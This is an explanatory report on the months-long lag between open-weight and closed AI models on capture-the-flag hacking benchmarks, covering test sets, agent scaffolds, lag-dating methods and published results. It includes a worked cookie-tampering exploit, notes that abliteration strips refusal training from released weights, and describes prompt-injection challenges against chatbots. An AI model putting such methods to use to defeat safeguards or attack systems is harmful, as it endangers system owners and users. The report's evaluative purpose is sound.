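# How far open-weight AI models trail closed models on capture-the-flag hacking tests

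## Open-weight models, closed models and capture-the-flag tests

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and gpt-oss are well-known families of open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so people can use the model only through the developer's service or a partner's. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models are closed.

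Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are hacking exercises in which a solver breaks into a prepared target and retrieves a secret string, the flag. Security students and professionals have long trained on them, and since 2023 researchers, governments and AI companies have also given them to language models. Because open-weight and closed models can attempt the same challenges, evaluators can compare their solve rates, the share of challenges each model completes under stated limits.

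The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a certain level of hacking skill and a freely downloadable model reaching the same level. Defenders care about its length because, until a downloadable model catches up, the skill is available only through companies that can monitor and restrict their users.

### What publishing the weights changes

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, lists several benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An organization can host the model privately, so no data goes back to the provider. It can adapt the model to one task and pay only for computing. The provider cannot later change or retire the model, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

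AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on cloud servers of its own choosing. It never queried the service of Z.ai, the Chinese company that made the model. CAISI used data-center chips, and people without such hardware have to rent it to run a large open-weight model.

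Publishing weights also takes control away from the developer. A company that hosts a closed model can monitor requests, block some of them with classifiers (programs that detect forbidden content), ban users, repair a safeguard after someone defeats it, and withdraw the model. Filters and monitoring are system-level safeguards, which run outside the model and are not included in published weights. Z.ai can filter requests to its own hosted copy of GLM-5.2, but a user can download the model and run it without the filter.

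Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is one protection that remains when a developer releases the weights. According to AISI, someone who has the weights can often reverse this training easily, and CAISI points to "abliteration", a technique that edits the parameters to suppress refusals. Closed models can also be misused, because users sometimes get past their safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into complying. The developer of a closed model can respond to a jailbreak, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot change the copies that other people already have.

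### A challenge from start to flag

CTF competitions began at the DEF CON hacker conference in 1993, according to *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024). In the attack-and-defense format, teams protect their own systems while attacking those of others. The tests in this report use the simpler "Jeopardy" format, in which each challenge stands alone and has one flag. Organizers usually sort the challenges into cryptography, forensics (recovering hidden data from files), "pwn" (taking control of a program through a memory error or similar flaw), reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), web security and a miscellaneous group.

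Here is an invented example of an easy web challenge. The description reads: "Our bakery keeps its best recipe on a page that only the admin can read. Log in as guest and find it." It also includes the address of a small website.

The solver logs in as a guest and opens the recipe page, which shows the message "Admins only." The site must have some way of telling guests from admins, so the solver looks at the cookie, a piece of text that the site stored in the browser at login. Its value is `cm9sZT1ndWVzdA==`. The two equals signs at the end suggest base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits. Unlike encrypted text, base64 can be decoded without a key, and the decoded cookie is `role=guest`.

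The flaw is that the site accepts whatever role the browser sends. The solver writes `role=admin`, encodes it as `cm9sZT1hZG1pbg==`, replaces the old cookie with the encoded text and reloads the recipe page. The page now opens, with `flag{sourdough_at_dawn}` at the bottom. The solver submits this string and gets the points.

Harder challenges hide the flaw better or require the solver to exploit several flaws in sequence. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes one such challenge, MOTP, from a Hong Kong competition. Its files leak a username and password, but the site also requires one-time codes. The program that checks the codes uses a loose comparison operator, so the solver can pass the check by sending the value `true` instead of a code.

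### How a model takes the test

A language model produces only text, so it needs a program around it, called an agent scaffold, to open a website. The scaffold gives the model the challenge description, takes a command from the model's reply, runs it inside an isolated virtual machine or container, and returns the output to the model. In the bakery example, the model would probably fetch the front page with one command, read the cookie in the output, decode it with a second command, and send the altered version with a third.

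Zhang and colleagues write this loop as three operations. At step *t* the agent has a memory *m*, and the environment is in a state *s*:

- Act: (*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = Act(*m*ₜ). The model reads its memory and writes a response *r*, which contains an action *a*.
- Execute: (*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ) = Execute(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ). The scaffold runs the action, which may change the environment and yields an observation *o*.
- Update: *m*ₜ₊₁ = Update(*m*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *o*ₜ). The scaffold adds the response and the observation to the memory.

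The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. In Zhang and colleagues' scaffold, the memory held only the initial prompt and the last three rounds, so a model could lose information it had discovered earlier.

The limit is usually a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Budgets differ widely between evaluators. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 rounds on each challenge, with at most 6,000 tokens of input and, for nearly all models, 2,000 of output per round, or no more than 120,000 tokens in total. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow cyber tasks, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls even that figure relatively low.

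CAISI allows one million "weighted" tokens on its CTF set. Output counts in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. The weights matter because an agent typically resends its growing transcript to the model at every step, so the total input becomes very large. For example, a model might write 200,000 tokens, receive 400,000 tokens of new input and process 20 million tokens of input in total. Its weighted use would be 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 692,000 tokens, which is within the limit.

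Results also depend on chance, since the same model may solve a challenge on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI therefore gives each model five attempts per task and reports the average success rate. Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt in their main experiment and took the best of three in a second experiment. A model that succeeds on two of five attempts scores 0.4 for the task under averaging and 1 under a best-of-five rule.

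The evaluator's program scores each answer automatically by comparing the submitted string with the correct flag, which is stored where the model cannot read it. This makes CTF tests cheap to run and leaves no dispute about whether an answer is right. But, as *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out, the check does not examine how the model got the flag. A model that has memorized a published solution gets the same score as one that solves the challenge itself.

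### The test sets

Five sets of challenges recur in comparisons of open-weight and closed models. They vary considerably in difficulty and in how much of their content is public.

InterCode-CTF is the oldest and easiest of the tests discussed here. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues at Princeton introduced it in *InterCode* (2023), using 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. The tasks are public, and each consists of an instruction, any files the solver needs and a hidden flag. Zhang and colleagues report that the tasks took the people who compiled them 3.5 minutes on average to solve, although *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) puts the hardest at the level of a junior professional. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excludes 10 faulty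 tasks, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) also leaves out some unsolvable ones. Two scores on InterCode-CTF may therefore cover different sets of tasks.

The challenges in NYU CTF Bench are roughly at university level. Shao and colleagues, at New York University, started from 568 challenges in the university's annual CSAW competition and checked by hand that 200 of them, from 2017 to 2023, still worked. Cryptography and reverse engineering account for 103 of the 200, and web security for only 19, so the benchmark tests some skills more thoroughly than others. The organizers assigned each challenge between 1 and 500 points based on their own judgment of its difficulty. All the challenges are public, and many are old enough to be in the models' training data. Zhang and colleagues note as a warning sign that, in the NYU results, Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals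 but scored nothing on the 2023 finals, which came after its training data ended.

Cybench, from Zhang and colleagues at Stanford, contains 40 public tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The researchers chose recent tasks to reduce the risk of memorized answers. They measure difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First solve time is a firmer measure than points because it records how teams performed rather than what organizers expected. By their comparison, a task with the top difficulty rating in the NYU set resembles a Cybench task with a first solve time of 45 minutes. According to *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), AI companies have widely adopted Cybench to test their models. With only 40 tasks, each is worth 2.5 percentage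 points, so small differences between two models mean little.

CTF-Archive-Diamond is CAISI's own benchmark. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI describes it as 285 difficult challenges from "pwn.challenge", a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University. This appears to be the university's pwn.college site, which hosts an open-source archive of past competition challenges. *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2025) explains that such archives exist because competitions typically last only a day or two and their servers then disappear. CAISI calls the benchmark public, so here too models may have seen some of the solutions in training. It has seven times as many tasks as Cybench, so it can detect smaller differences between models, but CAISI publishes no human solve times for it.

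AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks has 96 self-contained exercises in vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. AISI compares new models with older ones on a subset of 70. Of these, 18 suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the suite and used expert estimates for the rest; the longest task takes an expert about 12 hours. Zhang and colleagues observed in 2024 that AISI's CTF tasks were not open-source. Keeping the tasks private makes memorization less likely but prevents outsiders from rerunning the test. AISI has since added simulated attacks on whole networks, which its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* presents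 as the next step up from CTF challenges.

### The models and their release dates

The early open-weight models in these comparisons came mostly from Meta (Llama) and the French company Mistral AI (Mixtral). From 2025 the leading ones came increasingly from China: Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, GLM from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and DeepSeek's models. OpenAI has models in both groups, since it published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 but keeps its strongest models closed.

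| Period | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023), Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B (April 2024), Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), Claude 3 Opus (March 2024), GPT-4o (May 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | o1-preview (September 2024), o1 (December 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) |
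| Spring to autumn 2025 | Qwen3 (April), Kimi K2 (July), gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.1 (August) | o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | Kimi K2 Thinking (November) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November), GPT-5.2 (December), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February) |
| April to July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April), GLM-5.2 (June), Kimi K3 (weights announced for the end of July) | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 (April) |

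Models in the same row were released around the same time but differ in skill. To find an open-weight model's lag, an evaluator has to look back up the right-hand column for the closed model that performs similarly. The lag also depends on which closed models count as the frontier, the most capable models at a given date. For instance, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so a frontier that includes it differs from one limited to generally available models.

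CAISI's charts instead separate American models from Chinese ones. For the strongest models of 2026, this is nearly the same as separating closed models from open-weight ones. The two groupings differ for gpt-oss, which is American but open-weight.

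## How a difference in scores becomes a lag in months

If a closed model solves 60% of a set of challenges and an open-weight model solves 45%, they are 15 points apart. On an easier or harder set, the same two models might be 5 or 40 points apart. Evaluators therefore convert the scores into a lag in months. They use three main methods, which can give quite different answers from the same scores.

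### Three ways to date a lag

In an invented example, closed models score 20% at month 0, 40% at month 6 and 60% at month 12. At month 15, a developer publishes the weights of a model that scores 45%.

The simplest method is to match the open-weight model to a comparator, a closed model with about the same score, and count the months between the two releases. No closed model in the example scored 45%, so the evaluator has to choose one that scored lower or higher. The lag is 9 months if the comparator is the last closed model that the open-weight model beats, released at month 6, and 3 months if it is the first closed model that beats the open-weight model, released at month 12.

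The 9-month estimate is too long, because the open-weight model is better than anything that existed at month 6. But the 3-month estimate may be too short, because closed developers may have passed 45% internally well before they released the 60% model. The two estimates get closer when closed models come out more often.

The second method, interpolation, assumes that closed models improved steadily between releases. If the neighbors scored *S*₁ at time *t*₁ and *S*₂ at time *t*₂, closed models reached the score *S* at

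*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*S* − *S*₁) / (*S*₂ − *S*₁).

A score of 45% is a quarter of the way from 40% to 60%, so the date is a quarter of the way from month 6 to month 12, or month 7.5. The lag is 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 months. No closed model that scored 45% was available at month 7.5. Interpolation reflects the pace of development, while the 3-month figure measures how long a closed model scoring at least 45% had been available.

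The third method fits one straight line through the best closed models and another through the best open-weight models, then measures the horizontal distance between them. This needs at least two open-weight models, so this example assumes an earlier one that scored 30% at month 9. The closed line reached 30% at month 3, 6 months before the open-weight line, and 45% at month 7.5, 7.5 months before it. The lag is growing because the closed line rises by 3.3 points a month and the open-weight line by only 2.5. Extending both lines gives a forecast lag of 9 months at 60%.

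Fitted lines depend less on any single release, but they depend heavily on the start date the evaluator chooses. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Among earlier, non-reasoning models, the pace was 6 points a year. An 8-point gap therefore equals a lag of about 7 months at the newer pace and 16 months at the older one.

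Real scores show a similar spread between methods. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. It falls between two closed models, GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Matching Kimi K2.6 to GPT-5 gives a lag of 8.4 months, matching it to Gemini 3 Pro gives 5.0, and interpolating between them gives 6.8. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the scores alone are not enough to determine which model is the better match.

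In cyber tests, the lag also depends on which closed model is chosen as the match. AISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark read the same chart as placing V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Matching it to GPT-5 would give a lag of more than eight months.

### Item response theory

CAISI draws its trend lines through estimates of ability instead of raw percentages. It makes these estimates with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method developed for analyzing exams. Two students who each answer half the questions correctly on different exams have not shown equal ability if one exam was harder. IRT accounts for this by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark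 tasks as the questions.

Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI's software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures.

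The formula is easier to use with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the task's difficulty, so the ratio is the same for every task. CAISI scales ability so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in odds, and 200 points to roughly a threefold change. The ratio between two models' odds is then 10^(difference in points / 400).

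In its overall scores from May 2026, covering several fields besides hacking, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The difference is 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so V4 Pro's are 1 to 14, or a probability of about 7%. The same ratio gives the following chances on easier and harder tasks:

| GPT-5.5's chance of solving the task | DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance |
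|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 98.6% |

With IRT, models need not all take the same tests. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of its CTF challenges and used IRT to estimate its score on the full set. But the version CAISI chose, the one-parameter logistic model, gives each AI model a single ability score. An AI model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking would get a middling score that predicts neither well. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

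The lag depends on how subjects are weighted. For its May 2026 scores, CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, so hacking counted for a fifth. In July it also fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which is about six months older, on the overall scale, and similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which is about four months older, on the cyber scale.

To convert ability into time, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. A model counts as part of the frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI then fits one line to the American frontier and one to the Chinese frontier, starting with OpenAI's o1, which it treats as the first reasoning model at the frontier. A shaded band around each line shows the range of straight lines that are plausible at the 95% level. The method gave a lag of about eight months for V4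 Pro, and CAISI separately judged the model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

### Saturated tests and missing comparators

A test is saturated when the models being compared solve nearly all of it. Their scores are then too close to reveal a lag, even if the models differ greatly in ability. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99.9% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed 98.6% of the time. On 55 such tasks, their expected scores differ by less than one task, although V4 Pro's odds of solving each task are 14 times lower.

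Several tests in CAISI's suite are close to saturation. On PUMaC 2024, a set of 55 competition math problems, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%, so matching scores on that test alone would give a lag of zero. On PortBench, a private software engineering test, the same two models scored 44% and 78%. Saturation can also reverse the order of models. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025, another math test, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, though Mythos Preview was far ahead on the software and hacking tests. Mythos Preview's score had an uncertainty of 3.5 points, so the reversal is probably noise.

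A test that is too hard has the same defect, since a model that solves nothing gets the same score as one that almost solves something. IRT helps with a mixed set of tests because tasks that every model solves have little influence on the estimated differences, but it cannot help if every task is saturated.

Estimating a lag also requires testing closed models that are old enough. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example had tested only the closed model from month 12. The open-weight model scores below it, so closed models passed 45% by month 12 at the latest. The lag is at least 3 months, but the evaluator cannot tell from these data how much longer it is. Reporting it as "3 months" would present a lower bound as an estimate.

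The lag is still growing for closed models that no open-weight model has matched. At month 15 in the example, the 60% model has been unmatched for 3 months, and its final lag could be much longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) uses dotted lines in its charts to mark such models as open-ended. Leaving them out would tend to make the average lag too short, because the models that take longest to match are more likely to be missing. If an evaluator never tests the first open-weight model to catch up, the measured lag will be too long.

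### Choices that change the answer

The lag depends on which release dates the evaluator uses, and for the spread of hacking skill the relevant date is the day people can download the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, only 11 days later, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed it as the leading open-weight model on the institute's cyber index.

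For closed models, the possible start dates for the lag can be further apart. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so a lag counted from the announcement is almost four months longer than one counted from the release.

The lag also depends on which closed models the evaluator counts. Suppose that in the invented example a closed company had given a few selected customers a model scoring 50% at month 6. Counting that model raises the lag under the "first closed model that beats it" rule from 3 months to 9, because closed models would then have first passed 45% at month 6. CAISI's May chart covered only publicly released models, while its July results included the restricted Mythos Preview.

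Matching an open model to any closed model with a similar score, instead of to one that was the best closed model when it was released, will make the lag look far too short. In CAISI's May scores, V4 Pro's 800 points are close to the 749 of GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI had released only about five weeks earlier. CAISI used GPT-5.4 mini to compare prices, not to measure the lag.

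A lag also describes only one level of skill, and the gap to the best closed model can be much larger. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and measures each open-weight model's lag from the first closed model to score at least as high. GLM-5.2, with 51 points, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 on this measure, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had 60 points.

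The lag for one leading model can also differ from the average over several years. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14 months. Like CAISI's charts, that comparison groups models by country rather than by openness.

The choice of tests may affect the estimated lag most. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's suite, which included non-public tests, V4 Pro's closest match was eight months old. Developers choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its suite before seeing any scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compared separate groups of public and private tests and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor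 of two.

Two things could explain why open-weight models trail further on private tests than on public ones. Their developers may tune them more heavily for well-known public benchmarks, which would make the private results the better guide to real ability. But evaluators who want to keep private tests secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. The WeirdML team notes that this may inflate the gap. CAISI avoided this problem with V4 Pro by hosting the model itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

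Even with the same kind of public scores, the estimated lag depends on how they are combined. Haselhorst redrew a popular chart of the lag using the ECI, which is built with IRT, instead of the Artificial Analysis index, and got a noticeably different curve.

### The lag in general ability

The hacking results can be compared with estimates of the lag across all subjects. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of 3 months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. Its May 2026 update put the lag at 4 months, or 8 points, for January to May 2026.

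For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than that model. The number of days since then is that day's lag, and the published figure is the average of these daily lags. If the scores in the invented example were exact, the lag would be 3 months on the day the open-weight model appeared and would grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model arrived.

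The lag depends heavily on how Epoch AI tests for "not significantly better." Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark scores, recalculates the index each time, and counts an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open-weight models. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be strictly higher, the lag for early 2026 rose from 4 months to 6. Dividing the 8-point gap by the trend of 14 points a year gives a lag of about 7 months.

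Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and developers of closed models do not always release their most capable ones.

AISI's trends report, published in December 2025, puts the lag at four to eight months, based on two measures from other organizations. For each leading closed model, AISI counted the months until an open-weight model first matched or passed its score. The four-month figure comes from the Artificial Analysis index, which at the time combined eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and multilingual ability. The eight-month figure, which AISI describes as an upper bound, comes from time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

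| Source | Period or model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, daily average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI, daily average | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI | Late 2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 4 months |
| AISI | Late 2025 | METR time horizons | 8 months (upper bound) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | IRT scores in five fields | 8 months |

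According to AISI, the gap narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, and its size since then depends on the measure. AISI suggests that its two figures may differ because trailing developers tune their models for popular benchmarks, such as those in the Artificial Analysis index, or because open-weight models have more trouble with long tasks that require many actions.

A CTF challenge is more like the METR tasks than an exam because it takes many steps. If open-weight models struggle with multi-step work, their lag on CTF tests should be closer to eight months than four. AISI's cyber tests in July 2026 showed a lag of four to seven months.

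## University and independent comparisons on CTF benchmarks

In 2024, university researchers began running open-weight and closed models through the same agent scaffold on public CTF challenges. A security company and a Chinese laboratory published similar comparisons in 2025. None of the studies in this section reports a lag in months, but some tested enough models with known release dates that one can be calculated.

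### Scores near zero in 2024

Shao and colleagues tested three closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3) and two open-weight ones (Mixtral and Llama 3) on the 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench. Their scaffold provided a Linux machine with a command line, a decompiler (a program that turns compiled software back into readable code) and a tool for checking flags. Each model had five attempts at each challenge and got credit if any succeeded.

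GPT-4 solved 10 of the 200 challenges, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 solved 8 each, and Mixtral and Llama 3 solved none. These counts are calculated from the published percentages for each category.

Mixtral's and Llama 3's scores of zero may not be a fair measure of their hacking skill. All their failures were wrong answers, whereas GPT-4 gave up in 38% of its failures, ran out of rounds in 25% and submitted a wrong answer in 25%. A model that explores a challenge and gets stuck should sometimes run out of rounds, so Mixtral and Llama 3 may have guessed at flags without using the tools much. Neither had built-in function calling, which lets a model request a tool in a fixed format that a program can execute. The researchers wrote a workaround that described the tools in structured text, but it may not have worked well.

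A score of zero also cannot be converted into an exact lag. The test used a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and Llama 3, released five months later, did not match it. The lag was therefore at least five months under this setup, but it could have been much longer. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 200 challenges would still score zero about 13% of the time.

Open-weight models scored their first points on Cybench. Zhang and colleagues ran eight models on its 40 tasks, with one attempt per task. They also split every task into smaller questions, called subtasks, and ran the models again with these as a guide. For the MOTP challenge, for example, two of the subtasks are to find which file contains the account credentials and which contains the flaw in the code check. A model can earn partial credit for subtasks even if it never finds the flag.

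| Model | Group | Tasks solved without guidance (of 40) | Average share of subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 7 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 5 | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 4 | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | Closed | 4 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 3 | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open-weight | 3 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 3 | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open-weight | 2 | 8.2% |

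The best closed model solved four more tasks than the best open-weight models, which tied with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without guidance, no model solved a task that took the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, and no open-weight model solved one that took more than 9. The comparison rests on a few of the easiest tasks. When the researchers gave GPT-4o three attempts instead of one, it solved seven tasks instead of five. They did not give the open-weight models extra attempts, and a gain of two tasks would have brought Llama 3.1 405B up to GPT-4o's single-attempt score.

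The subtask scores separate the models better. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, scored well below Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. Closed models had therefore passed Llama's level at least four months before its release. The comparison included no closed models from 2023, so the maximum lag is unknown.

By early 2025, other researchers were getting higher scores from the same models by improving the scaffold. *D-CIPHER* (2025) compares two scaffolds using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The older one, EnIGMA, solved 13.5% of NYU CTF Bench, 20% of Cybench and 26% of a set from the training site HackTheBox. D-CIPHER, in which one agent plans the attack and others carry out parts of it, solved 19.0%, 22.5% and 44%. The 5.5-point gain on NYU CTF Bench is bigger than GPT-4's whole score in the original test, so a gap between an open-weight score from one paper and a closed score from another could be largely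 due to the scaffolds.

### DeepSeek R1 on AI-hacking challenges

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) uses challenges in which the target is an AI system. The solver might have to trick a chatbot into revealing a hidden string (prompt injection) or alter an image so that a classifier mislabels it (evasion). The researchers work at Dreadnode, a security company that hosts these challenges for human players. They gave 12 models 70 challenges and let each model write and run Python code for up to 100 steps. Most models had ten runs per challenge, but GPT-4.5 had about five because OpenAI withdrew it during the study.

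| Model | Group | Challenges solved at least once (of 70) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 43 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 39 | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | 34 | 36.9% |
| o3-mini | Closed | 33 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 30 | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 29 | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | 27 | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 24 | 20.3% |
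| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 22 | 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open-weight | 7 | 1.0% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | Open-weight | 2 | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 0 | 0.0% |

The paper's abstract describes closed models as far ahead of open-source ones and names Llama 4, with 7 challenges solved, as the best "truly open-source" model. It omits DeepSeek R1, which the paper's own model list classes as open. Including R1 shrinks the gap to Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 36 challenges to 14.

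R1 scored between GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, and o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, the same month as R1. For successful runs, R1 is (26.9 − 20.3) / (28.4 − 20.3) = 0.81 of the way from GPT-4o to o3-mini. If closed models improved steadily over the roughly 8 months between those two releases, they reached R1's level 0.81 × 8 = 6.5 months after GPT-4o, which makes the lag about 1.5 months. For challenges solved at least once, the fraction is (29 − 24) / (33 − 24) = 0.56, and the lag is about 3.5 months.

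Both estimates assume that closed models improved steadily between May 2024 and January 2025. Dawson and colleagues did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), o1-preview (September 2024) or o1 (December 2024). If Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have beaten R1, the true lag was at least seven months.

The gap was wider, in relative terms, on hard challenges. R1 succeeded in 40.0% of runs on easy challenges, against 65.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On hard ones, R1 never succeeded, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 14.0% of runs. But o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored zero on hard challenges. For all three models that scored zero, the hard challenges have the same defect as the 2024 tests.

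### Shanghai AI Laboratory's Cybench runs

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published the widest of these comparisons in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The lab tested 18 models, 13 of them open-weight, on Cybench's 40 tasks. It used a basic agent from Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, which gave the models a command line, Python and unrestricted internet access. Each model had one run per task, with up to three answers and 30 messages.

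| Model | Group | Date of version | Tasks solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open-weight | 28 May 2025 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 19 February 2025 | 9 |
| o4-mini | Closed | 16 April 2025 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | Closed | 14 May 2025 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 20 May 2025 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 20 November 2024 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Open-weight | April 2025 | 7 |
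| DeepSeek V3-0324 | Open-weight | 24 March 2025 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | July 2024 | 1 |

Most of these dates come from the models' version names and can precede the public release by a few days. The lag depends on the level of performance:

- **Seven tasks.** GPT-4o reached this level in November 2024 and Qwen3-32B in April 2025, about 5 months later.
- **Eight or nine tasks.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached both levels on 19 February 2025, and R1-0528 passed them on 28 May, 98 days later. That is a lag of about 3 months.
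- **Ten tasks.** Only R1-0528 reached this level, so there is no lag to measure.

The five-month figure is a lower bound, since GPT-4o was the oldest closed model in the test. In Stanford's 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already solved seven Cybench tasks. Counting from its release in June 2024 would make the lag about ten months, though that compares results from two different scaffolds.

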